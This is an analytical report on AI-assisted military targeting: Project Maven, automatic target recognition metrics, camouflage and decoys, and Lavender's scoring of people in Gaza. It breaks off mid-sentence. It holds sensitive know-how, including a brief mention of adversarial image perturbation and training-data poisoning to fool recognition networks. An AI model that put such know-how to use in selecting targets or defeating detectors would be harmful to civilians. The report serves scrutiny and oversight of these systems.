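# How AI finds, identifies and ranks military targets before the decision to attack

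## The steps between a sensor reading and an attack

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, rank the targets and match each one with a weapon or some other means of affecting it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on NATO doctrine and conversations with over fifty practitioners, estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of this work. Much of their work is going through images, intercepted signals and reports, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of it. The decision to attack stays, at least formally, with a commander who holds engagement authority, the power to order or approve an attack on a particular target.

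AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) use AI to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations for decisions they are meant to make themselves. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, give the examples of flagging relevant information (analysis), forecasting enemy movements (prediction) and nominating a target (recommendation). An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS does harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Some machines can operate in either role. The US Patriot air defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode,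 in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Scholars dispute where the boundary between the two categories lies in law and in practice. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" implies that the software helps, and they find cases in which the software seems to diminish the human role.

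### The targeting cycle

The main US targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases. In the first, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, states the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. In the second, staff officers develop targets by treating the adversary as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and looking for the parts whose loss would serve the commander's objectives. In the third, specialists pair weapons with targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves a ranked list of targets and subordinate commands assign forces to them. Units plan and carry out their missions in the fifth phase, and analysts assess the results in the sixth. The phases overlap, and staff return to earlier ones as the situation changes.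 NATO uses much the same cycle.

Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for the first phase is still more an aspiration than a fact. The uses they find in press and expert accounts start with drawing up and ranking target lists and continue through tracking, weapon choice and damage assessment. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, also places current use mainly in planning, targeting and attack evaluation.

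Target selection in this scheme takes place over several phases. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, on which the member states sit, approves broad sets of targets before the cycle begins, and staff then narrow them down. Ekelhof argues from this that much of the selection happens at desks, days or weeks before the weapon is used, and that people debating autonomous weapons have wrongly looked for it at the weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) similarly argue in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* that strategic, operational and tactical commanders all make critical decisions, and that each level can influence the others. An AI-DSS that determines which of 500 buildings an analyst examines first therefore affects the selection before anyone with engagement authority has seen a list.

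### Nomination, vetting and validation

A target that staff plan in advance passes through a series of lists. In the first step, target nomination, someone proposes a person, object or place as a target. Analysts open an electronic folder on it, collect intelligence until the folder meets a set standard, and then move the entry to a list of candidates.

Two checks follow. Target vetting assesses whether the intelligence is accurate and current, for example whether the warehouse in the folder is still a munitions store. Target validation assesses whether an attack would be lawful, comply with the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force) and serve the commander's objectives. In the US system, a board or similar body validates targets with advice from military lawyers. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such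 as a ban on a certain munition. The services then nominate targets from these lists again, this time for a fixed period such as one day's air operations, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the final ranking.

Staff also keep a no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless the places lose their legal protection. NATO can list a place for policy reasons alone, so Germany entered a reservation in the alliance's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that attacking such a place would not always break the law.

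The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because that would overload the intelligence agencies, and an unfavourable answer from those agencies does not bind the commander. This limit made sense when people produced the candidates by hand, but it looks harder to justify as the number of candidates grows. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, cites a European general's ambition to identify 3,000 targets per day, or one every 29 seconds. Software can produce more candidates, but it does not increase the number of people who know enough to check them, such as whether a given warehouse changed hands last month.

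All this describes deliberate targeting, which applies when there is time to put a target into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff find too late for the plan, or that they knew about but did not expect to attack in the current period, usually 24 hours. Both kinds of targeting can apply to buildings and vehicles. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, notes that planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and that a bridge can become urgent within minutes if enemy troops reach it early. According to the Joint Chiefs, the same standards of diligence apply to both kinds, but staff may know a target in less detail when they attack it under dynamic targeting.

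### A truck and a lawful target

Suppose a drone films a truck with a covered load beside a barn, thirty kilometres behind the front. Nobody has planned for the truck. Software draws a box around it on the analyst's screen and labels it "truck".

That output combines detection, which is noticing that something stands out from the background, with classification, which is assigning it to a class of objects. Identification establishes which truck this is, or at least whose it is. These are all claims about the vehicle, and better sensors make each of them easier to support. The claim that the truck may lawfully be attacked is different because it applies international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, to one vehicle at one time and in one place.

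Three rules of IHL govern the question:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians and must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing another weapon or another hour.

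An ordinary object becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* applies this test to the property of technology companies. A truck that brings shells to a battery meets the test, but no longer does once its owner has gone back to hauling grain. A truck that serves only as an ambulance keeps its protection even if it belongs to the enemy's army.

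The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which describe what it is and which sensors can detect, from its functional characteristics, which describe what it does. It warns that functional characteristics usually can't be observed directly, so analysts have to infer them and often have to speculate. A classifier trained on pictures of vehicles recognises physical characteristics, but the legal test depends largely on function. Even a perfect classifier would therefore leave the legal question open, and a high accuracy figure for recognising trucks does not measure accuracy in finding lawful targets.

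The ICRC concludes in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that a human must determine whether an object is a military objective. It accepts that commanders may use AI decision-support systems to help make that judgement, and that careful use may reduce civilian harm.

### The truck in the kill chain

Militaries call the steps they apply to a single target the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the US targeting cycle, these steps fall within the fifth phase. For a planned target, the military mostly uses them to confirm earlier decisions. The truck by the barn was not a planned target, so nearly all the decisions about it have to be made during these steps.

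In the **find** step, software scans the drone's video and reports the truck. Staff compare the detection with the commander's guidance and decide whether to pursue it now, pass it to the planners, keep watching or drop it. AI makes this step faster. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* says the ministry's Avengers software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. The ministry does not explain how it measured that share or give the number of false alarms, so an analyst can learn little from the figure about how far to trust a given detection. At this step staff control where the sensors point, and nobody has yet approved any use of force.

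In the **fix** step, analysts need exact coordinates and positive identification, which means being as certain as the operation's rules require that an object or person is a lawful target. They turn a second camera on the barn and see men in uniform lifting long crates onto the truck. Software can help by matching the video with radio intercepts from the same spot. The Joint Chiefs list the evidence that can support identification: visual recognition, electronic emissions, transponders that separate friend from foe, and other physical techniques. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what the object is, and a person has to connect the crates with a rocket battery. The staff apply the identification criteria that the commander issued in the first phase.

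**Track.** When the truck drives off, tracking software follows it from frame to frame and from one sensor to the next, while staff decide which sensors to spare for it. Then it passes under some trees, and two similar trucks come out on the far side. Staff no longer know which truck their information from the barn applies to, so under US doctrine they will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the search as well.

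In the **target** step, operations staff validate the truck against the law, the rules of engagement, the commander's guidance and the lists of protected and restricted places. Others choose a weapon and estimate the danger to civilians. AI can rank the truck against competing targets, propose an aircraft that is close enough and suitably armed, and help estimate the danger to civilians. The holder of engagement authority then decides whether to attack. This may be the joint force commander or, for an urgent target, someone at a lower headquarters with a better view of the situation. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a limit set for the theatre, the case goes up to the US defence secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs also say that a casualty estimate can inform the decision in such a case but cannot by itself determine it. In the example, the truck has stopped outside a farmhouse,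 and the commander approves an attack on condition that the crew wait until the truck is back on the open road. This condition is a precaution in the legal sense.

**Engage.** Software may send the order to an aircraft in seconds, but identification continues until the weapon is released and afterward, in case the situation changes. If a school bus pulls up behind the truck, the crew must hold fire, even if the commander approved the attack ten minutes earlier.

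**Assess.** Analysts estimate the damage, and image-comparison software can speed this up. Staff do not normally recommend another attack based on this first estimate, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. A burnt-out truck confirms a hit, but it is harder to establish whether the truck was carrying rockets. An armed force that does not go back and check will count a mistaken identification as a success.

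The Ukrainian ministry says that arranging a fire mission by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or more from detection to opening fire, and that AI mainly helps by shortening every step without replacing any. The military case for this is strong because a target such as a truck can move away before it is hit. But the total time also includes the minutes a commander spends doubting the software's result, so a force that measures itself by total time has a reason to cut those minutes as well as the time spent searching video.

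### From automatic target recognition to the war with Iran

Computers were used in targeting long before machine learning was. For decades, air defence crews have used systems that pick out objects in the sky and present them as possible targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe these older tools as rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote the steps and the same input always gave the same output, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

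Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "tank". Early versions compared an image with stored templates or with features that engineers had picked by hand. In the 1990s, US defence researchers collected a large set of radar images of military vehicles, known as MSTAR, which scientists could use to compare their methods. These earlier programs did best when the scene resembled the test data. ATR advanced in the 2010s with neural networks, which learn their own features from large numbers of labelled images.

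The US Department of Defense adopted the new method through Project Maven, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Deputy defence secretary Robert Work founded it in a memo of 26 April 2017, with initial funding of about $70 million. Its first task was to find objects in drone video. By that December, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the software.

Google was one of Maven's contractors. Its share was small, around $9 million by most estimates, but thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract. The data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. Maven continued, and its budget reached $221 million in fiscal year 2020. It also grew beyond video into a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence. The platform's user interface is called the Maven Smart System.

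Wars then supplied data for these systems and created demand for them. Ukraine's defence ministry now gives developers access to 5 million labelled frames from military missions, showing objects such as tanks, artillery, infantry groups and drones. In Gaza, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military used AI to propose buildings as targets and, +972 Magazine reported, to score people as suspected fighters with a system named Lavender. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System had helped to suggest, locate and prioritise targets. The count shows the pace of the campaign, but not how many of those targets the software found, how many were already in folders that analysts had built up over years, or how long anyone spent checking each one.

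## Detecting and recognising objects in images and other sensor data

Automatic target recognition software draws boxes around objects such as trucks in drone video. It is also used to look for tanks in satellite photographs, ships in radar images and people in infrared video. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 US Army exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps studied the images and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. Recognition is much harder in a war, because the enemy decides where the tank stands, what covers it and how many dummies stand near it.

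### What each sensor shows and misses

Each sensor records one kind of physical signal, and software cannot recover what the sensor never picked up.

| Sensor | What it records | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Reflected visible light | Shape, colour, markings, fine detail | Most things in darkness or under cloud, smoke, leaves or a roof |
| Thermal infrared camera | Heat from surfaces | People and warm engines, by day or night | Objects as warm as their surroundings; colour and most markings; anything behind thick cloud |
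| Imaging radar | Echoes of its own microwave pulses | Metal objects and changes on the ground, at night and through cloud | Colour and markings; moving objects smear or appear in the wrong place |
| Moving-target radar | The change in frequency of echoes from moving objects | Position and speed over a wide area | Parked vehicles, and usually the type of vehicle |
| Radio receiver | Signals from radios and radars | The kind of transmitter and its rough location | Anything that keeps silent |

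Radar can detect objects through cloud. Thermal cameras work in darkness and light haze, but thick cloud blocks them, although *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, says that both radar and infrared can see through clouds. In a radar image, a truck appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the side being viewed, so a network that has learned the pattern from one side may not recognise the truck from another.

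Objects can also be too small to recognise easily, especially in images taken from space. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery for the US military and took over much of Maven, compared the task with airport passport checks. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the passport camera's picture, he said, and the traveller is standing there voluntarily. The objects his agency looks for fill about two hundred-thousandths of one percent of the image, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise, and somebody is probably trying to hide them. In an image of a billion pixels, that share is 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide, so only a few pixels may distinguish a missile launcher from a long lorry.

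### From labelled examples to a scored box

Developers start with example images, in which people draw a box around each object of interest and name it. Whitworth wants analysts with thirty or forty years' experience to pass on what they know by labelling images. One planned round of labelling would cost more than $700 million, according to a news item on NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

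The training program then shows the images to a neural network, which outputs its own boxes and names. The program measures how far these are from the human labels, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Afterwards, the developers test the network on labelled images they kept out of training. If these come from the same flights as the training images, the test will be too easy, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical.

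More examples help the network to pick up finer details, but only up to a point, according to the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point. The paper adds that the method works where an object has a definable signature. A tank has such a signature, but the category "vehicle that carries ammunition" does not, because almost any vehicle can do that. The network can also recognise only the classes that people gave it. If nobody labelled crane lorries, it will either miss a crane lorry or assign it to the class it most resembles, which could be "launcher".

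In use, the software cuts a large image into tiles and proposes many possible boxes in each. It computes a score for every class in every box, so one result might read "launcher, 0.83". Where several boxes cover the same object, it removes the duplicates. It then shows the analyst only the boxes that score above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the analyst sees the box scored at 0.83, but if it is 0.9, the analyst never sees that box.

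Testers need a rule for when a box counts as correct. They usually divide the area that the software's box and the human's box share by the total area that the two cover together:

overlap = shared area / combined area

A common rule accepts a detection if the class is right and the predicted box has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box, meaning that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. That is accurate enough to point an analyst to a vehicle, but not to aim a weapon at it, which requires coordinates from a separate calculation.

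In video, a tracker links detections from frame to frame. It predicts where each object will appear next from its last position and speed, then matches that prediction to a nearby detection that looks similar. The tracker can therefore keep following a truck that the detector misses in one frame out of five, and it can discard false detections that appear in only one frame. But thirty consecutive frames add much less evidence than thirty separate observations would. They show the same object from nearly the same angle, so a detector that mistakes a crane for a launcher in the first frame will probably do so in the thirtieth.

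Using several sensors can provide more information than using one. The software either merges their data before it looks for objects, or runs a detector on each sensor's data and compares the results. In both cases it has to match the data by location and time. If a radar image is ten minutes older than a photograph, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h has moved almost seven kilometres between them, and the software may treat two vehicles as one or count one vehicle twice.

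Maven puts satellite images, radar, infrared, phone locations and social media posts on one map. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, it outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says it has 179 data feeds in an interview with Jon Bateman, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The number of feeds is a poor measure of how much evidence supports any one target, because most feeds will have nothing on a given truck, and two that do may both draw on the same satellite pass.

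### Precision, recall and calibration

Testers judge a detector by comparing its reports with what was really there and counting the true positives (TP, targets it reported), false positives (FP, other objects it reported as targets), false negatives (FN, targets it missed) and true negatives (TN, other objects it did not report as targets). They calculate the main measures from these counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of reported targets that really are targets.
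- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of real targets that the system reports.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of other objects that the system wrongly reports.

Low recall means that enemy weapons are missed, and low precision means that analysts are shown the wrong objects, some of them civilian. Press reports usually give a single "accuracy" figure, which could refer to any of several measures. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all examined objects that are classified correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total, and it is nearly useless when targets are rare. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, a program that never reports a launcher still classifies 99,900 vehicles correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9% and a recall of zero.

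In war, recall is also much harder to measure than precision. An armed force can estimate precision by following up the reports it receives and counting the wrong ones. To measure recall, it would have to know which targets its software missed, and the best-hidden ones are likely to be missing from its own records too. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its Avengers software identifies 70% of enemy equipment, but that recall figure can only cover equipment that somebody eventually found.

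Calibration concerns the confidence score. A detector is well calibrated if, for every score s,

P(correct | score = s) = s

so that about 800 of every 1,000 detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Nothing in the training guarantees this. Developers check it by sorting test detections into bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share that were right, and they can rescale the scores if the two differ. Whitworth says Maven informs the holder of engagement authority of "levels of confidence". A commander who reads 0.9 as nine chances in ten is relying on calibration, whether or not anyone has checked it for the place and season in question.

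In one test, an experimental Air Force targeting program was far less accurate than its confidence scores implied. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well under perfect conditions, when a sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its scores implied 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in 2021, said the program was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, says the 25% figure came from "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. The result does not carry over to systems in service, but it does show that users cannot count on a low score to warn them when the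 software is unreliable.

### A hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

Suppose that software examines those 100,000 vehicles with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both numbers sound good. It finds 90 of the 100 launchers. It also reports 1% of the other 99,900 vehicles, which makes 999 false reports. Precision is therefore

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

and eleven out of twelve reports are wrong. The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines, which here is one in a thousand. One can see its effect more directly by writing the result as odds:

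true reports : false reports = (targets / other objects) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

The first factor, 1/999, describes the place where the force uses the detector, and the second, 90, describes the detector itself. Because the starting odds are so low, most of the detections are wrong even though each one raises the odds ninetyfold.

The table shows what happens if the force changes the threshold or adds a second sensor. The recall and false-alarm rates for the two other thresholds are made up for illustration, since the real trade-off varies between detectors. The second sensor is as good as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's.

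| Setting | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False reports | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original threshold (recall 90%, false alarms 1%) | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Lower threshold (recall 98%, false alarms 5%) | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Higher threshold (recall 70%, false alarms 0.1%) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Both sensors must report the vehicle | 81 | 19 | 10 | 89% |
| A report from either sensor is enough | 99 | 1 | 1,988 | 5% |

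A higher threshold removes nine tenths of the false reports but triples the number of missed launchers. The right threshold depends on the circumstances. A force under missile attack may prefer the lower one and accept thousands of false reports, if it has people to check them. At one minute per vehicle, a single analyst would need 18 hours to check even the original 1,089 reports, and operators who see false alarms all day may stop looking closely.

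Requiring both sensors to agree finds more launchers than raising the threshold, with a tenth of the false reports. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. An optical camera and an imaging radar fail for different reasons, but a long lorry with a metal tube on its back could look like a launcher in both images. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed 20% of the first sensor's false reports instead of 1%, 200 false reports would remain and precision would drop from 89% to 29%. Two networks trained on the same images, or two satellites with the same type of camera, are likely to share many of their errors, so confirmation by two sources is weak evidence unless it is clear how independent they are.

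A higher base rate of targets raises the detector's precision. In a column of 100 military vehicles, 50 of them launchers, the original detector would find 45 launchers and produce an average of 0.5 false reports, so its precision would be 99% with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before. Manson describes American officers using an argument about base rates to explain why they would accept weaker recognition in a Pacific naval war than in a city. They expect merchant ships and small boats to have had time to leave, so nearly everything still in a given area of sea would be hostile. The argument holds only if the civilians have left, and the detector cannot establish that.

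Base rates also affect what a confidence score means. Developers often train and test on collections in which targets are common, because they would otherwise need enormous numbers of empty images. If half the vehicles in a test set are launchers and a detector is perfectly calibrated on it, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 9 to 1. Among the 100,000 vehicles, only 1 in 1,000 is a launcher, so the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1%. Developers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in a war they have to estimate it.

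### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Maven is the best-documented military recognition system, and even its record consists of scattered numbers that measure different things.

The first accuracy figures for Project Maven date from its initial deployments in late 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into combat trials in the Middle East with video from ScanEagle drones. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, describes a much worse start in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it with a contractor's help, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's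 detections were wrong. The two figures may not conflict, because the conditions differed and the 80% could be the share of objects that the software named correctly once it had found them, whereas Kraus is describing the share of all detections that were correct.

The most quoted figures, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, are that Maven was correct about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, with Maven falling below 30% in bad conditions. Later accounts differ on what these figures measured. Livingstone describes the task as identifying objects and says the drop came in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that the figures come from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. A report on the news platform Nordot says more specifically that the task was to identify a tank using various types of imagery, and that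 the 30% figure applied to snow. If that is right, the 60% is closest to recall for one class of object, and precision can't be calculated from it because the false-alarm rate is missing.

These accuracy figures date from 2024 or earlier and do not describe the software in use in 2026, because the military has since retrained and replaced models. There appear to be no later official figures. The NGA's web page lists several objectives that Maven has helped US commands with, including making the models at least as accurate as people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The NGA gives no number and does not say which models have met that standard. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the agency's director reported millions of detections a day and an 80% improvement in the time the models take to produce them. He said nothing was more vital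 in targeting than telling combatants from non-combatants, but then named the speed of the models as the best measure of the year. Faster detection is useful when a truck is about to drive off, but speed does not measure how often the detections are correct.

Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited two models under a new scheme, and SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that a further accreditation campaign for computer-vision models runs until 21 July 2026. The scheme would be the natural place to publish precision and recall by object, sensor and terrain. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a model's recall fell to 30% in snow would move in snow. But the public can't check a claim that a model performs as well as a human without at least knowing the task.

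In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, broadcast in August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60% and called this not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She named no source for the range, but it matches the lowest and highest figures in the 2024 Maven data. An accuracy figure alone does not support her conclusion, because it does not show which mistakes the software makes. At 60% accuracy, the other 40% could be tanks that the software overlooked, which would endanger no civilians, or buses that it labelled as tanks, which would endanger civilians unless somebody caught the mistake. The published data do not separate these two kinds of error.

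Software can be useful even if it recognises objects less accurately than people do. *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* notes that algorithms can exceed people in the scale at which they identify objects, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Suppose analysts recognise 84% of the tanks in the images they look at but have time for only a tenth of the images. They will find 8.4% of all the tanks. Software that recognises 60% and checks every image will find 60%, and analysts can then review its reports. This is the strongest argument for automatic recognition, but it only supports using the software to decide where people should look, not substituting its labels for their judgement.

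Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones that the US is developing, where the software would have to work without an analyst. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms and gave them large amounts of data on Chinese ships, and in a demonstration the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes the disappointing outcome partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone.

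### New surroundings and bad weather

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Maven encountered this problem immediately. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said the software still worked at its first location, but the place differed from the training videos. There might be more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals the network had never seen. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for refining the algorithm. Analysts corrected its mistakes, and the corrections became new training data.

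The problem came back in 2022. Maven's training data had emphasised deserts, and according to Manson, the algorithms US European Command used at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, pressed the contractors for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. People had worked on these points before the Americans passed them on, and the counts don't show an error rate, but they suggest that retraining made a poor system useful within a few months. The column was a favourable case, with many large vehicles close together on a road and few civilian vehicles among them.

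Retraining has since become faster. Whitworth described an NGA tool called GAMBLER that lets units in the field train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. This can correct for distribution shift if somebody notices the shift, but the Air Force program's high scores showed no sign of one. A unit that trains a model overnight also has little time to test it on images not used in training, and may have few such images.

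Retraining solves only some of the problems that bad weather causes. Snow changes the background, covers part of the vehicle and alters its outline, but a network can learn to handle this from enough pictures of vehicles in snow. Fog or cloud keeps light from reaching the camera, and training cannot restore detail that the image does not contain. The force then needs to use a different sensor or wait. If it does neither, it should expect low recall, meaning that the network will miss many of the objects present. If the network detects nothing, the force should take this as a sign that the camera captured little, not that the area is clear.

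### Camouflage, decoys and deception

Military object recognition differs from most other uses of the technology because an enemy, unlike scrub or snow, responds to the software.

Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets, not more", because they are all camouflaged. This is his estimate for software on drones near the front, not a trial result. The Ukrainian ministry claims 70% for Avengers, which analyses video away from the aircraft. Different equipment and ways of counting could explain the gap. Matviyuk's company builds semi-autonomous drones and wants to automate more of the operator's work, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the software can do. He thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives, where targets are in the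 open.

Decoys lower precision. A good dummy looks like what the network was trained to detect, so in a narrow sense the detector makes no error when it reports one. If 100 dummies are added to the 100,000 vehicles and pass for launchers on both sensors, the two-sensor setting will report 81 real launchers, 10 other vehicles and 81 dummies, and precision will fall from 89% to 47%. Adding sensors helps only if one of them records something the dummy lacks, such as the heat of an engine or the movements of a crew over several days. Dummies fool people too, but an analyst who has been fooled once can warn colleagues the same evening, whereas every copy of a network will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

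An adversary can also try to deceive the software itself. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person would notice little or no difference. An adversary might also try to corrupt the network's training data. Both are harder in the field than in a laboratory, because distance, light and viewing angle keep changing and the adversary rarely has access to the network. How often either has worked in combat is not publicly known. The possibility of such attacks limits what a test can prove, because a force measures recall and precision only against the deceptions it has thought of.

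The trade-off between missed targets and false alarms is worst when an enemy disguises weapons as civilian objects. If it moves rockets in ordinary lorries, the software's launcher class no longer covers them, and recall, the share of real targets detected, falls. Developers can raise recall again by adding such lorries to the training data as targets, but the software then also flags lorries of the same type driven by farmers and hauliers.

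## Scoring people as suspected fighters

Cameras are of little use for finding fighters who wear no uniform and live among civilians, so intelligence services look for them in records of phone calls, chat group membership and where phones are overnight. Software can go through this data for an entire population and score each person by how closely their records resemble those of known members of an armed group.

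The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published that December, draws on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the military disputes much of what they said.

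### From known fighters to a list

Developers start with people whom analysts already count as members of the armed group. They turn the records of these people, and of everyone else, into features, which are facts that software can compare between people. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in 2021, gave examples in a book he published under a pen name: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. The book does not mention Lavender, but three people told the Washington Post that much the same things raised a person's Lavender score, as did being named in Hamas files.

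A training program then estimates how much more common each feature is among known fighters than among other people. One simple way to combine the features is to multiply odds, as with the launchers in the previous section. Suppose 30,000 of 1,000,000 people are fighters, so a person picked at random has a 3% chance of being one. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Feature in the person's records | Fighters who have it | Others who have it | Odds multiplied by | Chance of being a fighter so far |
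|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares a chat group with a known fighter | 60% | 5% | 12 | 27% |
| Changes phone every few months | 50% | 10% | 5 | 65% |
| Moves house often | 40% | 8% | 5 | 90% |

Someone with all three features scores 90, although no single feature is strong evidence and none records anything the person did in a fight. Multiplying is also only accurate if the features are independent, so the score is too high if people who move house also tend to change phones. More complex models can account for this, but nobody outside the Israeli military has published which model Lavender used.

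According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. The colonel in charge of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre had described this kind of procedure in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. His slides showed a system that took in data on known Hamas operatives, picked out their features and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to the operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that people make the final decisions, and that the system had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads during the fighting of May 2021.

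### Bad labels, shared behaviour and borrowed phones

Errors can start with the training examples. A source who worked with the data scientists training Lavender told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without being fighters. The source objected that training on these workers' communications made the software more likely to pick out civilians in the general population. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who has left the group, counts as an operative. Analysts have to answer such questions before training starts, and the software then applies their answers to everyone it scores.

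Analysts also lack good examples of the opposite kind. They have files on known fighters but seldom on people they have confirmed to be civilians, so everybody else goes into the training data as unknown, including the fighters they have not found. Statisticians have a correction for this. If the known fighters are a random fraction c of all fighters, then for a person with records x

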